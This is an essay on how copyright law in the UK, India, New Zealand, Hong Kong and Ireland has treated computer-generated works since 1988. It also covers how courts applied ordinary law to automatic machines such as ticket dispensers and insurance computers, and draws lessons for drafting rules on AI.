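# How well earlier laws anticipated autonomous machine output, and what they teach about drafting AI rules

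## Background: copyright, authorship and five laws on computer-generated works

In copyright law, a computer-generated work is a text, picture or piece of music that a computer produces when no human counts as its author. The United Kingdom legislated for such works in 1988. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Ireland followed between 1994 and 2000, about two decades or more before generative AI came into wide use. In the same period, courts applied ordinary law to machines that issued tickets, renewed insurance policies and traded currencies. Drafters of AI rules have few other chances to see how a rule about autonomous machine output ages, because most such rules are only a few years old.

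The problem that the five legislatures set out to solve makes sense only against the ordinary rules of copyright.

### What copyright protects, and why it needs an author

Copyright is a property right that lets its owner stop other people from copying a work, issuing copies to the public, performing it, broadcasting it or adapting it. It covers expression but not facts, so anyone may reuse the dates in a history book, but not the historian's paragraphs. The categories of protected work are broader than their names suggest. In the British Act of 1988, as Parliament passed it, "literary work" includes tables and computer programs, and a map or chart can be an "artistic work" whatever its artistic quality. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, keeps that version of the Act online.

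Section 9 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines the author as the person who creates the work. The author is the first owner of the copyright, unless he or she made the work as an employee, in which case the employer usually owns it. The length of protection also depends on when the author dies. In 1988 British copyright in a book or a painting lasted for 50 years after the author's death; Britain and Ireland now give 70 years, India 60 and New Zealand 50. When a firm owns the copyright in a staff illustrator's drawing, those years are still counted from the illustrator's death. Authorship can also determine whether a country protects the work at all. Under New Zealand's *Copyright Act 1994*, for example, a work can qualify if its author is a citizen or resident of New Zealand, or a company incorporated there.

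A work with no author therefore has no first owner, and its copyright term can't be counted from an author's death. Legislatures can fix this with a deeming rule, which treats someone as having a legal status whether or not they actually have it. The usual statutory phrase is that the author "shall be taken to be" a specified person.

A text, picture or piece of music must also be original to have copyright, and naming a deemed author does not by itself make it original. An original work need not be novel or good. Patrick Goold, a copyright scholar writing on the blog of City, University of London, explains originality as a relationship between the author and the work: in current UK and EU law, the work must be the author's own intellectual creation and flow from free and creative choices. New Zealand's Act defines only when a work is not original, which is to the extent that it copies another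 work or infringes its copyright. The test differs by country, and in Britain it has changed since 1988, which causes problems for works without a human author.

Not every work made with a computer is computer-generated. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a photographer who takes a picture, edits it with an AI tool and is still its author. Such a picture is usually called an AI-assisted work, meaning a work made with AI that still expresses a human's own creative choices. Ordinary copyright covers it in Britain, the EU and the United States, without any need for the five special provisions.

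### Works that need no human creativity

A UK government report calls texts, art and music "authorial works". It uses "entrepreneurial works" for sound recordings, films, broadcasts and the typographical arrangement of published editions, where copyright rewards investment. Protection for these works doesn't depend on human creativity, so a recording of birdsong has much the same protection as a recording of a quartet. Irish law makes a similar distinction in its terminology. A 2022 document from the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, distinguishes the copyright of authors from the "related rights" of performers, producers and broadcasters.

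Deeming rules are routine in this part of the law. Section 9(2) of the British Act makes the producer the author of a sound recording and the publisher the author of a typographical arrangement, though the publisher may never have touched the page. The term usually runs from an event, such as the making or release of a recording, so nobody has to die for the clock to start. (Films are now a partial exception. In Ireland their term depends on the lives of the director, the writers and the composer.)

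In 1988, Parliament originally defined the author of a recording or film as the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for making it. The next subsection, on computer-generated works, used the same formula with "creation" in place of "making". A 1996 amendment replaced the formula for recordings and films with named roles, the producer and the principal director, but New Zealand's Act still has both versions side by side. The drafters seem to have taken a rule for rewarding investment and applied it to works where the law otherwise rewards creativity.

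The division also limits the effect of the special clauses. If an AI system produces a song, the recording has its own copyright regardless of who or what composed the tune. An AI-written article or an AI-made still image has no comparable second copyright, so a clause on computer-generated works makes the most difference for these works.

### The five provisions

The laws differ on whether they define "computer-generated", whom they deem to be the author, how long protection lasts, and whether moral rights apply. Moral rights belong to the author personally, whoever owns the copyright. The main ones are the right to be named and the right to object to derogatory treatment of the work.

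| Law | Definition | Deemed author | Term | Moral rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1988 Act | "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author" (s 178) | Person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" (s 9(3)) | 50 years from the end of the year of making (s 12(7), originally s 12(3)) | Neither main right applies (ss 79, 81) |
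| India, 1957 Act, as amended in 1994 | None | "the person who causes the work to be created" (s 2(d)(vi)) | No special term; the general rule is 60 years after the author's death (s 22) | No exception for computer-generated works (s 57) |
| New Zealand, 1994 Act | As in the UK (s 2) | As in the UK (s 5(2)(a)) | As in the UK (s 22(2)) | Neither main right applies (ss 97, 100) |
| Hong Kong, Ordinance cap 528 (1997) | As in the UK (s 198) | As in the UK (s 11(3)) | As in the UK (s 17) | Neither main right applies (ss 91, 93) |
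| Ireland, 2000 Act | Generated by computer where "the author of the work is not an individual" (s 2) | As in the UK (s 21(f)) | 70 years from the date the work is first lawfully made available to the public (s 30) | No exception for computer-generated works (ss 107–119) |

Britain, New Zealand and Hong Kong have in substance the same law on computer-generated works. *Reviving 'computer-generated works'*, an article on Hong Kong's options, describes the Hong Kong clause as identical to the British one. The only difference is that WIPO's text of the Hong Kong Ordinance has "is taken to be" where the British Act has "shall be taken to be". The Hong Kong and New Zealand statutes both carry notes referring to the British section. All three, along with Ireland, use what can be called the arrangements test, under which the author is the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for creating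 the work. New Zealand's Act expressly adds that this author may be a company. This causes no difficulty over the copyright term, because the 50 years run from the making of the work.

India's version, the shortest, says the author is whoever causes the work to be created. In the Indian Copyright Office's text, it is the last item in a list of authors, after the composer, the artist, the person taking a photograph and the producer of a film. The Act defines "computer" and "computer programme" but not "computer-generated", so an Indian court would have to decide how much human involvement takes a work outside the clause. The Act also sets no special copyright term for these works. The general term of 60 years after the author's death works well enough if a human caused the work, but the Act provides no obvious term if a company did.

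Ireland borrowed the arrangements test but changed nearly everything around it. The Oireachtas' *Unofficial Consolidated Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 as amended* defines a computer-generated work as one whose author is not "an individual", while the British definition requires that there be no human author. The Irish deeming clause covers recordings, films and databases as well as texts, art and music, because the Act's definition of "work" includes them all. The Irish term is also longer and starts later. If a computer generates a map in 2010 and its owner first publishes it in 2070, British copyright will have expired at the end of 2060, but Irish copyright will run to the end of 2140. Under section 33, Irish copyright ends 70 years after creation if nobody has lawfully made the work available by then.

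Of the five laws, Ireland's produces the oddest result on moral rights. The sections that legalblog.ie's *Moral Rights* reproduces contain exceptions for news reporting, encyclopaedias and works that belong to an employer, but none for computer-generated works. On a literal reading, a person who arranges for a machine to write a poem may insist on credit as its author, and may object to distortions of it that would prejudice "his or her reputation". The British, New Zealand and Hong Kong drafters avoided this by excluding computer-generated works from both rights.

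### Is the British provision unique?

The minister who introduced the British clause described it as the first of its kind. Four other laws in the table now have a similar clause, although the British one is often said to have no counterpart elsewhere. South Africa's Copyright Act, which is not in the table, also contains an arrangements test for computer-generated works. Most countries, including the United States and China, have no such provision.

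The UK government's 2026 report, which proposes to repeal the clause, avoids the error but makes two smaller ones. One is that it wrongly lists Singapore, alongside India, New Zealand and Hong Kong, as having similar protection. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has no clause deeming anyone the author of a computer-generated text, picture or tune, and its Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a literary work needs a human author (*Asia Pacific Publishing v Pioneers & Leaders*).

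The list should also include Ireland. The lawyer Barry Scannell, quoted in Irish Legal News' *Ireland at odds with EU on copyright and AI*, points out that section 21(f) remains on the Irish statute book. This omission matters more than the stray mention of Singapore. The British report treats the EU as a place without protection for computer-generated works. That is correct about EU law, but Ireland, a member state, has protected such works since its Act of 2000.

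### Three ways to write a rule about technology

Anyone drafting a rule for a new machine has to choose what the rule refers to, and road law shows three options. The offence of careless driving is technology-neutral because it concerns conduct, so it covers a driver distracted by a sandwich as well as one distracted by a touchscreen. The ban on using a hand-held phone at the wheel is technology-specific because it applies only to that device. A capability-pegged rule applies once a system can do a stated thing, or once a measurable stand-in for that ability passes a stated level. British law on electric bicycles uses both tests. A rider needs no licence or insurance if the motor stops assisting at 15.5 miles per hour, a direct limit on what it can do, and has a continuous power rating of no more than 250 watts, a stand-in for ability. A machine that exceeds either limit counts as a motor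 vehicle.

Copyright statutes contain many technology-specific provisions, some of which became outdated quickly. The British Act of 1988 defined a broadcast as a transmission by "wireless telegraphy" and put cable programmes in a separate category, with a page of exceptions for services such as internal business networks. Britain repealed the clause on the authorship of cable programmes in 2003. New Zealand merged broadcasts and cable programmes in 2008 into a single category, "communication work", which covers transmissions to the public by any means. Ireland rewrote its definition of "broadcast" in 2009 and again in 2019, moving from "wireless means" to "electronic transmission". Hong Kong still has a separate category for cable programmes.

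Through all this, Britain, New Zealand and Ireland did not change the wording of their authorship clauses for computer-generated works. The drafters may have chosen better words, or hardly anyone may have relied on the clauses, so nobody had a reason to change them.

The clauses are hard to place among the three kinds of rule. They name a technology, the computer, but the term is broad enough to cover both a weather-mapping program of the 1980s and a large language model. Except in India, the rule depends on a legal fact, that the work has no human author (in Ireland, no individual author). No clause requires the machine to reach a particular level of capability. Capability still matters, because the more of the expressive choices a machine makes, the more of its output has no human author. A clause written with weather maps and statistical tables in mind therefore comes to cover novels and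 portraits without any change to its text.

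## Forecasting the technology: what the drafters of 1988 expected

When British ministers asked Parliament to protect computer-generated works in 1987, they were not certain that any computer could yet produce one. Ten years earlier, an official committee had found no need for a special rule, and the government had planned to do without one as recently as April 1986. It changed its mind after lobbying from people who expected the courts to leave computer output unprotected.

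### Official views from 1977 to 1986

In 1977 a committee under Mr Justice Whitford reported on the whole of British copyright law. The statute then in force, the Copyright Act 1956, did not mention computers. The committee regarded a computer as a tool like a slide rule or a paintbrush, though far more sophisticated. It reasoned that computer output always had a human author, who was whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data. Several people might qualify, but the law already had rules for joint authors, so the committee saw no need for new ones. An American commission came to much the same conclusion in 1978.

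In its 1981 Green Paper, a consultation document, the government still assumed that some human was the author, but suggested it should be the person responsible for running the data through the programmed computer. This would have moved authorship from the people who prepared the machine to the person who used it.

Ministers had dropped that idea by the White Paper of April 1986, which set out the government's firm proposals. They intended to decide who held copyright in computer output by the ordinary test of who had contributed the skill and labour. If nobody had, the output did not deserve copyright. Officials had therefore allowed for output with no human author, and were content to leave it unprotected.

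The programs of the time gave the drafters little reason to worry about authorship. The painter Harold Cohen had exhibited drawings by his program AARON at the Tate Gallery in 1983, and in 1984 an American publisher promoted *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a program called Racter, as the first book written by a computer. But Cohen had written AARON's rules for composing a picture, and Racter's programmers had supplied templates for its sentences, so a court could easily have found a human author for the drawings or the book.

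### What the lobbyists wanted

Eighteen months after the White Paper, the government introduced a Bill that did protect works without a human author. The fullest account of the lobbying behind the clause is *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an article in the *Intellectual Property Quarterly* based on archival research. The lobbyists feared that the 1956 Act protected computer output only if a human author directly controlled both the conception and the execution of the work. A meteorologist may conceive of a weather map, but if a computer calculates where the lines go, the meteorologist has not executed it in any ordinary sense. On the lobbyists' reading, a rival could perhaps have copied the map freely.

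Ong (2025), in *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, says the lobbyists came from the young software and computing industries and worried that investors would stay away if competitors could copy the output. Ong cites no source for this, but it fits the archival article, which says the lobbyists asked for a related right, similar to the protection of sound recordings and films. Such a right would have rewarded investment regardless of who had been creative.

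The 1988 Act treated computer-generated works much like sound recordings, with the same kind of owner, a similar term and, after an amendment, no moral rights.

Parliament left computer-generated works among literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which have to be original, although the lobbyists had asked for something closer to the separate category for recordings. British courts then required little originality, which may be why the condition caused so little concern.

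### The Bill in Parliament

Lord Beaverbrook introduced the Bill in the House of Lords on 28 October 1987 on behalf of Lord Young of Graffham, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry (Hansard, 1987). Lord Young opened the second reading, the debate on a Bill's general principles, on 12 November. He told peers that nobody in 1956 could have foreseen the advances since then in computing, broadcasting and photocopying, and that the new law had to allow for further development.

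His first example was computer-generated works. Hansard records him saying that "it may already be feasible for a computer to generate works" to which nobody could ascribe human authorship. He called such works "potentially valuable" and said the Bill would give them copyright.

This was a cautious forecast. Lord Young did not name a machine, an industry or a date, and he made no prediction about the quality of the works. The clause did not need one, because it would have no effect until somebody produced a work without a human author. A forecast made too early would therefore do very little harm.

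The UK government's 2026 report describes the aim of the clause in more commercial terms, quoting from the same debate the hope that investment in AI systems could "be made with confidence". The words are the Earl of Stockton's, though a reader would naturally take them for Lord Young's because they directly follow a quotation from him. Stockton chaired a publishing company and sat on the council of the Publishers' Association, and he declared his interest before welcoming the clause as "far-sighted". Ministers may well have shared his hope, given what the lobbyists had asked for, but the quotation is evidence of what a publisher wanted from the clause, and Lord Young's own explanation was less specific.

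Several peers expected the new Act to last for a generation. Lord Morton of Shuna, speaking for the opposition, said that so long and technical a Bill "must be intended to last for at least 30 years" and would need close scrutiny in committee. Lord Denning, the retired judge, also hoped for at least another 30 years, which was about the age of the Act being replaced. Stockton wanted the Bill to anticipate some of the developments of the early 21st century. A life of 30 years would have taken the new Act to 2018, four years before ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public.

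Most peers wanted to discuss subjects other than computers. Many spoke about home taping, because the government had promised a levy on blank tapes and then abandoned it. Others complained about photocopying or the ownership of photographs. Lord Kilbracken, a journalist, found it curious that a Bill for an age of high technology still referred to "wireless telegraphy", a phrase he could not remember hearing since he left the Navy in 1945.

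Kilbracken also asked who "undertakes the arrangements" for a film. He said it might be the director, the producer or perhaps the producer's secretary. In committee on 30 November, according to Hansard, Lord Morton asked whether the producer, the director or a company such as Warner Brothers had made the arrangements for *Moby Dick*. Lord Beaverbrook answered that the formula worked satisfactorily for films and would do so for sound recordings.

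He had some grounds for confidence, because the 1956 Act already used the formula for films. But another peer, Lord Lloyd of Hampstead, explained that it had caused so little trouble because nobody would make a film without first settling who owned the copyright. Because of these contracts, the courts had not had to decide what the phrase meant. The drafters were about to apply it to a kind of production that had no such settled practice, so its success with films was little evidence of how it would work there.

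Lord Morton reminded the committee that a court could not consult the debates to find out what an Act meant. What ministers expected computers to do would therefore count only if it appeared in the words of the Act. In 1992 the courts relaxed the rule against consulting debates.

### Late changes to the clause

As introduced, the Bill did not exclude computer-generated works from moral rights. Early in 1988 Lord Beaverbrook moved amendments to exclude them. According to Hansard, he explained that moral rights protect personal creative effort, and that the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". Peers accepted the amendments without debate. Ireland's Act of 2000 has no such exclusion, so it resembles the British Bill as introduced.

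Lord Beaverbrook's explanation indicates that ministers pictured an arranger who contributed money, equipment and organisation, but nothing creative. They do not seem to have considered someone who types a detailed description of a picture, rejects twenty versions and keeps the next. That person has made some creative effort, even if a court decides that it falls short of authorship.

The last changes came on 2 November 1988, when the Lords considered Commons amendments. Lord Young said that a computer-generated work "by definition, has no human author", and one amendment made clear that neither the ordinary rules on an author's death nor the rules for unknown authors affected its fixed copyright term.

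A related amendment concerned old works whose authors nobody can trace. The Bill already allowed people to use such a work if they could reasonably assume that the author had been dead for 50 years. But Lord Young remarked that the author of a computer-generated work "will in many cases be a corporate body" (Hansard, 1988), and this test makes no sense for a company. The amended clause therefore let people use a work if they could reasonably assume that its copyright had expired.

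The smallest amendment removed the "a" from the Bill's definition of a computer-generated work as one generated by "a computer". Lord Young, who asked peers to make the change, said it should not matter "whether one computer is used, or several", according to Hansard. The amendment was probably a precaution, since the Interpretation Act 1978 already provided that the singular normally includes the plural. The amended wording suits current technology, because a large AI model typically runs on many processors at once. However, both Ong and the UK government's 2026 report still include the "a" when quoting the definition.

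The Bill received royal assent on 15 November 1988.

### The outputs they had in view

According to the UK government's 2026 report, the clause was meant to cover statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, as well as AI-generated content. Lord Young gave no examples in his 1987 speech, but the report's list fits the machines of the 1980s.

A weather office would feed readings from its stations into a program, which calculated the pressure at each point and plotted a map. The programmers had decided how the machine should draw any map, and the staff had supplied that day's readings, but nobody had decided where that day's lines would go. A statistical table raised the same difficulty if a program selected and calculated the figures.

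Expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists, wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules, and programmed a computer to apply the rules to individual cases. A medical system, for example, might produce a report giving a diagnosis and the reasons for it. The specialist had never seen the patient and the programmer might know no medicine, so it was unclear which of them, if either, had written the report.

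Each of these systems did one job. An organisation had to buy or build the system at considerable expense and employ people to run it. Because only one organisation was involved, the person who made the arrangements would usually have been easy to identify. An investor might also have wanted protection, because a map that was expensive to produce could be copied for almost nothing.

### What they foresaw and what they missed

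The drafters' main prediction was right. Machines began to produce texts, pictures and music for which it is hard to identify a human author, and some of this output is valuable. Lord Young was also right to treat the number of machines as irrelevant.

The drafters do not seem to have foreseen how cheap the output would become. The UK government's report contrasts the 1980s, when producing such works could be difficult and costly, with today, when anyone can produce them in large quantities at very little cost. The clause does not distinguish between the two, so a picture that took ten seconds to generate has the same claim to 50 years of copyright as a map from a national weather centre. There is now serious doubt about whether the clause's investment purpose survives in these conditions.

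The drafters also did not expect the public to use these machines. Lord Young's typical author was a company. The government now thinks that, for a general-purpose AI system, the deemed author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. The rule was meant for a modest number of organisations that could take legal advice and write contracts, but it now covers anyone who uses an AI system on their phone.

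The drafters' biggest omission was probably general-purpose systems. A weather-map program drew only weather maps, so the organisation that installed it had already decided what kind of work it would produce. The developer of a large language model doesn't know whether the next user will ask for a sonnet or a tenancy agreement. Building the system and using it to make a work are now separate activities, often carried out by strangers, and the phrase "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" can describe either.

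The forecast of a legal gap was only partly correct, even for the outputs considered in 1988. In the 1990s the UK introduced a database right to implement a European directive, and the government thinks this right probably now protects compilations of weather data. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* adds that the courts have been willing to give ordinary copyright to highly automated output, contrary to what the lobbyists feared. Whitford himself had done so as a judge in the Express Newspapers case in 1985, two years before the Bill. The article concludes that less and less is left for the clause to cover, and that Parliament could repeal it without causing much uncertainty.

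The lobbyists' forecast about machines was early but broadly right. Their forecast about judges was wrong, and it created the apparent need for a new rule. For drafters, predicting how courts will apply existing law to a new technology is as important as predicting what the technology will be able to do.

### How the clause spread to four other countries

New Zealand, India, Hong Kong and Ireland had inherited their copyright laws from Britain or modelled them on British law, and all four were revising them for reasons that had little to do with machine authorship.

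New Zealand's previous Act, of 1962, had followed the British Act of 1956. In 1994 its government needed a new statute quickly to meet the intellectual property obligations of the new World Trade Organization, and modelled it on the British Act of 1988. Those obligations required countries to protect computer programs and certain compilations of data, but not works without human authors. The clause protecting such works seems to have come with the rest of the British text, and the statute's notes referring to the British sections support this.

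India kept its 1957 Act and amended it. The 1994 amendments dealt with several effects of new technology, including the copying of software, and the clause on computer-generated works was a small part of them. The drafters may have chosen "causes the work to be created" over the British wording about arrangements because the Indian Act had no such wording for them to copy. Even for films, the Act treats the producer as the author and defines the producer as the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making the work.

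Hong Kong had the most pressing deadline, because the British Act of 1956 still applied there and would cease to apply when British rule ended on 1 July 1997. In the last days of June, the legislature passed a local Ordinance closely based on the 1988 Act. Continuity mattered more than originality, which probably explains why the clause is a near-exact copy.

Ireland was also under outside pressure. It was late in carrying out European directives on copyright, and in 1997 the United States brought a complaint against it at the World Trade Organization over its copyright law. The Act of 2000 replaced a 1963 statute that, like New Zealand's, had followed the British Act of 1956. The Irish drafters were the least inclined to copy, and their changes to the definition and the term suggest that they gave the subject some thought. But neither European law nor the trade rules required the clause.

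The four adoptions are therefore weak evidence that the British forecast was good. They show that the clause was available and looked harmless enough to include in a larger reform. The four countries also couldn't have learned much from British experience. An article in JIPLP (2019), an intellectual property journal, found that the English courts had mentioned the clause only once in its first 30 years, and called the approach "something of a legislative backwater". That mention came in 2006, six years after the Irish Act.

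Legal scholars nonetheless praised the clause for years and recommended it to other countries. Goold disagreed in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (2021) and advised other countries to think carefully before adopting it.

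## Deciding whether a new rule is needed: how courts applied ordinary law to automatic machines

A drafter who suspects that a new machine has opened a gap in the law can write no rule and leave the problem to the courts. Until 1986, British ministers intended to do this with computer output. Judges in several countries have decided disputes about automatic machines without a special rule. In contract law, they generally held somebody bound by what the machine had done. In copyright, they found a human author behind the machine in the early cases, but found none in two Australian cases.

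### Photographs

Courts faced this problem with the camera a century before they faced it with the computer. In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. A lithographic company sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies. Sarony sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, in March 1884.

The American Constitution allows Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors". The company argued that a photograph is not a writing and has no author, because a camera transfers the features of a person or object to a plate, and the operator adds no thought of his own.

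Justice Miller, writing for the Court, read both words broadly. An author is the person to whom a thing owes its origin, and "writings" include any form in which an author makes ideas visible. Early Congresses had protected maps, charts and etchings, and had probably left out photographs only because photography did not yet exist. Miller concluded that Sarony was the author because, before exposing the plate, he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and coaxed out the expression he wanted.

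That reasoning does not help a person who simply points a camera and presses the button. Miller conceded that the company's description "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph", and said the Court was not deciding that point.

Congress had already listed photographs by name in the copyright statute, so the Court had only to decide whether the Constitution allowed that. The case therefore falls short of proving that old copyright law can be applied to a new machine.

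Miller drew support from *Nottage v Jackson*, an English decision of 1883 about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had arranged the sitting with the team's captain and sent an employee to take the picture. They claimed to be its authors, but the judges held that the employee was the author. Making the business arrangements did not make the owners authors under ordinary law, but it might well do so under the British clause of 1988 if a computer had made the picture.

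### The American commission of 1978

In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works and asked it to study works that people create with computers. In its 1978 *Final Report*, the commission called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what a human directs it to do.

They had looked at the uses they knew about, in which a program could select notes and arrange them into a composition, fill in the frames of an animated film, or turn raw economic data into a forecast that looked nothing like the data. In every case, they thought, the result came from the database, the program's instructions and the decisions of the person using the machine, and that person was the author. Writing the program or supplying the data gave nobody a claim to the output, just as a novelist does not become the author of a translation.

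The American commissioners cited Britain's Whitford committee in support, since both bodies agreed that the law needed no new rule. But the Whitford committee had treated the people who devised the instructions and supplied the data as authors, while the commissioners chose the user. The two bodies could therefore have given the copyright in the same weather map to different people. Existing law may look adequate because nobody has yet had to apply it to a case with two plausible authors.

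The commission also required "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". A fully automatic work would therefore get no copyright, although the commission did not expect the question to arise. It accepted that the prospect of machines creating independently was too speculative to consider at that time, relying on a letter from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and who then ran Stanford University's AI laboratory.

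It recommended that Congress and the Copyright Office continuously monitor how computers affect authorship, and that the Office report to Congress if legislation seemed necessary. This is a better way to decline to write a new rule than the one British ministers had in mind, because it makes someone responsible for noticing when the facts change.

### Prize grids in the *Daily Express*

The tool argument succeeded in an English court in 1985. The *Daily Express* was running a competition, "Millionaire of the Month", that used five-letter sequences and five-by-five grids of letters. According to Hart's *Copyright and computer generated works* (1988), the defendants, including the *Liverpool Daily Post*, argued that the letters had no human author because a computer had prepared them.

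Mr Justice Whitford likened this to saying that a pen is the author of whatever someone writes with it. Mr Ertel, who worked for an American contractor, had carried out all the necessary operations, and a good deal of skill and labour had gone into the grids and sequences. The judge called the computer "no more than a tool" and granted the *Express* its injunction.

The pen is not a good comparison. A writer chooses each word, but according to Hart the machine generated the letters at random, so it is unlikely that anyone chose which letter went in which square. Ertel's skill went into the process. This was enough in 1985, because English judges then looked for skill and labour and cared little about which part of the work involved it. A grid of random letters would be harder to protect under the current British test, which looks for free and creative choices.

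Hart, who chaired the copyright committee of the British Computer Society, knew about the decision but still wrote in June 1988 that there was "some doubt" whether computer-generated works had copyright. He added that he knew of no other case on the subject. One ruling by a High Court judge had evidently not reassured the industry. One drawback of leaving a question to the courts is that they may answer it correctly and still leave the people affected uncertain for years.

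### Telephone directories and safety data sheets

Unlike British law, Australia's Copyright Act 1968 has no clause on computer-generated works. Three judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, noted this difference in 2009 in *IceTV v Nine Network*, a case about television schedules. The difference soon mattered to the telephone company Telstra, which had sued a competitor over Telstra's White Pages and Yellow Pages directories for eleven regions.

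Telstra had some reason to expect success, because in 2002 the Federal Court had protected its directories because of the labour and money that went into them. But nobody in that case had asked what difference automation made, and *IceTV* had since shifted the emphasis to an author's independent intellectual effort, directed at the particular form of the work.

Telstra and its publishing subsidiary filed 91 affidavits to explain how they produced their phone directories, and the evidence counted against them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd* (2010) describes the process. Staff typed in about 15 per cent of the listings, and the rest entered the database automatically. Software checked the listings against rules on fonts, spacing and prohibited words. For each new edition, the system carried over the previous year's listings,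 and a routine called Book Extract then selected, sorted and formatted them, filing a "$" sign as if it were the word "dollar". Staff corrected errors and adjusted the layout, using a program that scored each page out of 100 for following the rules.

Chief Justice Keane concluded that the computer system, not the staff, had compiled the directories. In his view, authorship of a compilation comes from selecting and arranging the material, and here the software had done both. Gathering the data came before compilation, and none of the people who did it had any conception of the form the finished directory would take. Justice Yates accepted that gathering material can be part of an author's work, but pointed out that copyright protects only the work in its material form (quoted in Hearsay's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd*).

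Justice Perram limited the tool argument. In a passage that barnoldlaw's *Directories Case* (2010) quotes, he accepted that a person who controls a program can be an author so long as he or she is "directing or fashioning the material form of the work". He treated a person who does not control the form differently, comparing the program in that case to an aircraft flying on autopilot.

Acohs, a company that produces safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals, had a similar experience. Lavan's *Copyright in source code and digital products* explains that someone typed data about a chemical into the company's Infosafe system, which generated the source code that displayed the sheet on a screen. Acohs claimed copyright in both the code and the sheets. It sued in 2004 and lost on the code twice in the Federal Court of Australia, in June 2010 (*Acohs Pty Ltd v Ucorp Pty Ltd* (2010)) and in March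 2012 (*Acohs Pty Ltd v Ucorp Pty Ltd* (2012)).

The programmers who wrote Infosafe had not written the code for any particular sheet, and the staff who entered the data had not written any code. Acohs argued that the two groups were joint authors. IPwars' *Acohs v Ucorp or the limits of implied licences* (2012) reports that this argument failed because the groups had not been collaborating. Acohs did keep its copyright in the data sheets that its own employees had written.

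Whitford's committee and the American commission had both assumed that the rules on joint authorship would cover computer output with several contributors. Those rules failed in *Acohs* because each group of contributors had done part of an author's work, at a different time and without working with the other, and the law had no way to combine the parts. Whitford had an easier case in 1985 because one man had carried out the whole process for one competition. Telstra had hundreds of contributors, many of whom it could not identify, and had bought most of its software from other firms.

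Telstra won in 2002 and lost in 2010 under the same Act, which shows that existing law can change while a legislature relies on it. The two decisions do not prove that Australia needed a special clause. A British-style clause would have given the directories an author, but they would still have had to be original. It is also not obvious that the public loses when a phone book is free to copy. Telstra printed basic White Pages entries free of charge and earned its money from advertisements and paid enhancements, so it had a reason to publish with or without copyright.

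### A car park and an insurance computer

A copyright court can decide that a work has no author, which leaves anyone free to copy it. A contract court has less freedom because someone has usually suffered a loss by the time of the trial, and the judge must decide which side bears it.

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove into a new automatic car park in the City of London. A traffic light changed from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed on the premises, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. When Thornton returned for his car, he was badly hurt in an accident that the trial judge considered half the company's fault. The company relied on the condition, and the case reached the England and Wales Court of Appeal as *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (decided in 1970, reported in 1971).

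In older cases about railway and steamship tickets, judges had treated the ticket as the company's offer. The passenger could, in theory, read the conditions and hand the ticket back to the clerk. Lord Denning thought this was a fiction even on the railways and made no sense for a machine. A customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", he said, but cannot get his money back. He therefore reasoned that the proprietor makes the offer earlier, by holding the machine out as ready for use. The customer accepts by putting money in the slot or, in this case, by driving up to the light. The ticket arrives after the parties have made the contract, so it cannot add conditions.

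On this analysis, the proprietor makes one general decision in advance, and the machine turns it into a separate contract with each customer. Nobody at the company has to know that a particular contract exists. Later courts have found this analysis very useful, though Lord Denning was the only one of the three judges to adopt it. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his opinion on when the parties had made the contract, and Sir Gordon Willmer declined to say more about it. All three agreed that the company had done too little to bring the condition to Thornton's attention, an argument that would also have succeeded if a human attendant had served him.

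In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, a computer provided insurance cover that its owner plainly did not want to provide. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without this information, the company's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., 44 minutes before the crash.

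State Farm argued that it had not knowingly given up its right to refuse. A waiver requires a party to know all the facts and give up the right intentionally, and the company blamed "the inexorable processes of a computer". The judges replied that if the computer did not "think like a man", that was "man's fault", because a computer acts only on the information and directions of its human programmers.

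The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, the renewal notice went out on 10 October, and the company did not reject the claim until 18 November. The court held that one part of a company is responsible for what another part knows. It could therefore rely on what State Farm's employees knew, and did not have to decide what would happen if only the computer could have detected the problem.

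### Statutes for electronic agents

By the 1990s businesses were exchanging orders between computers with no person watching, and some lawyers worried that a court might find no agreement in these exchanges. Legislatures responded by writing the earlier cases' approach into statute.

The American version is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds independently, without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The word "agent" is slightly misleading, because a human agent is a separate person with duties to an employer or client. The official commentary treats an electronic agent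 as a tool, and its actions as those of the person using it.

The commentary assumed that programs would act only within preset instructions, but it also said that programs able to learn from experience and modify those instructions might appear during the life of the Act. It suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. This was good foresight for 1999, but it did not lead to a rule for such programs.

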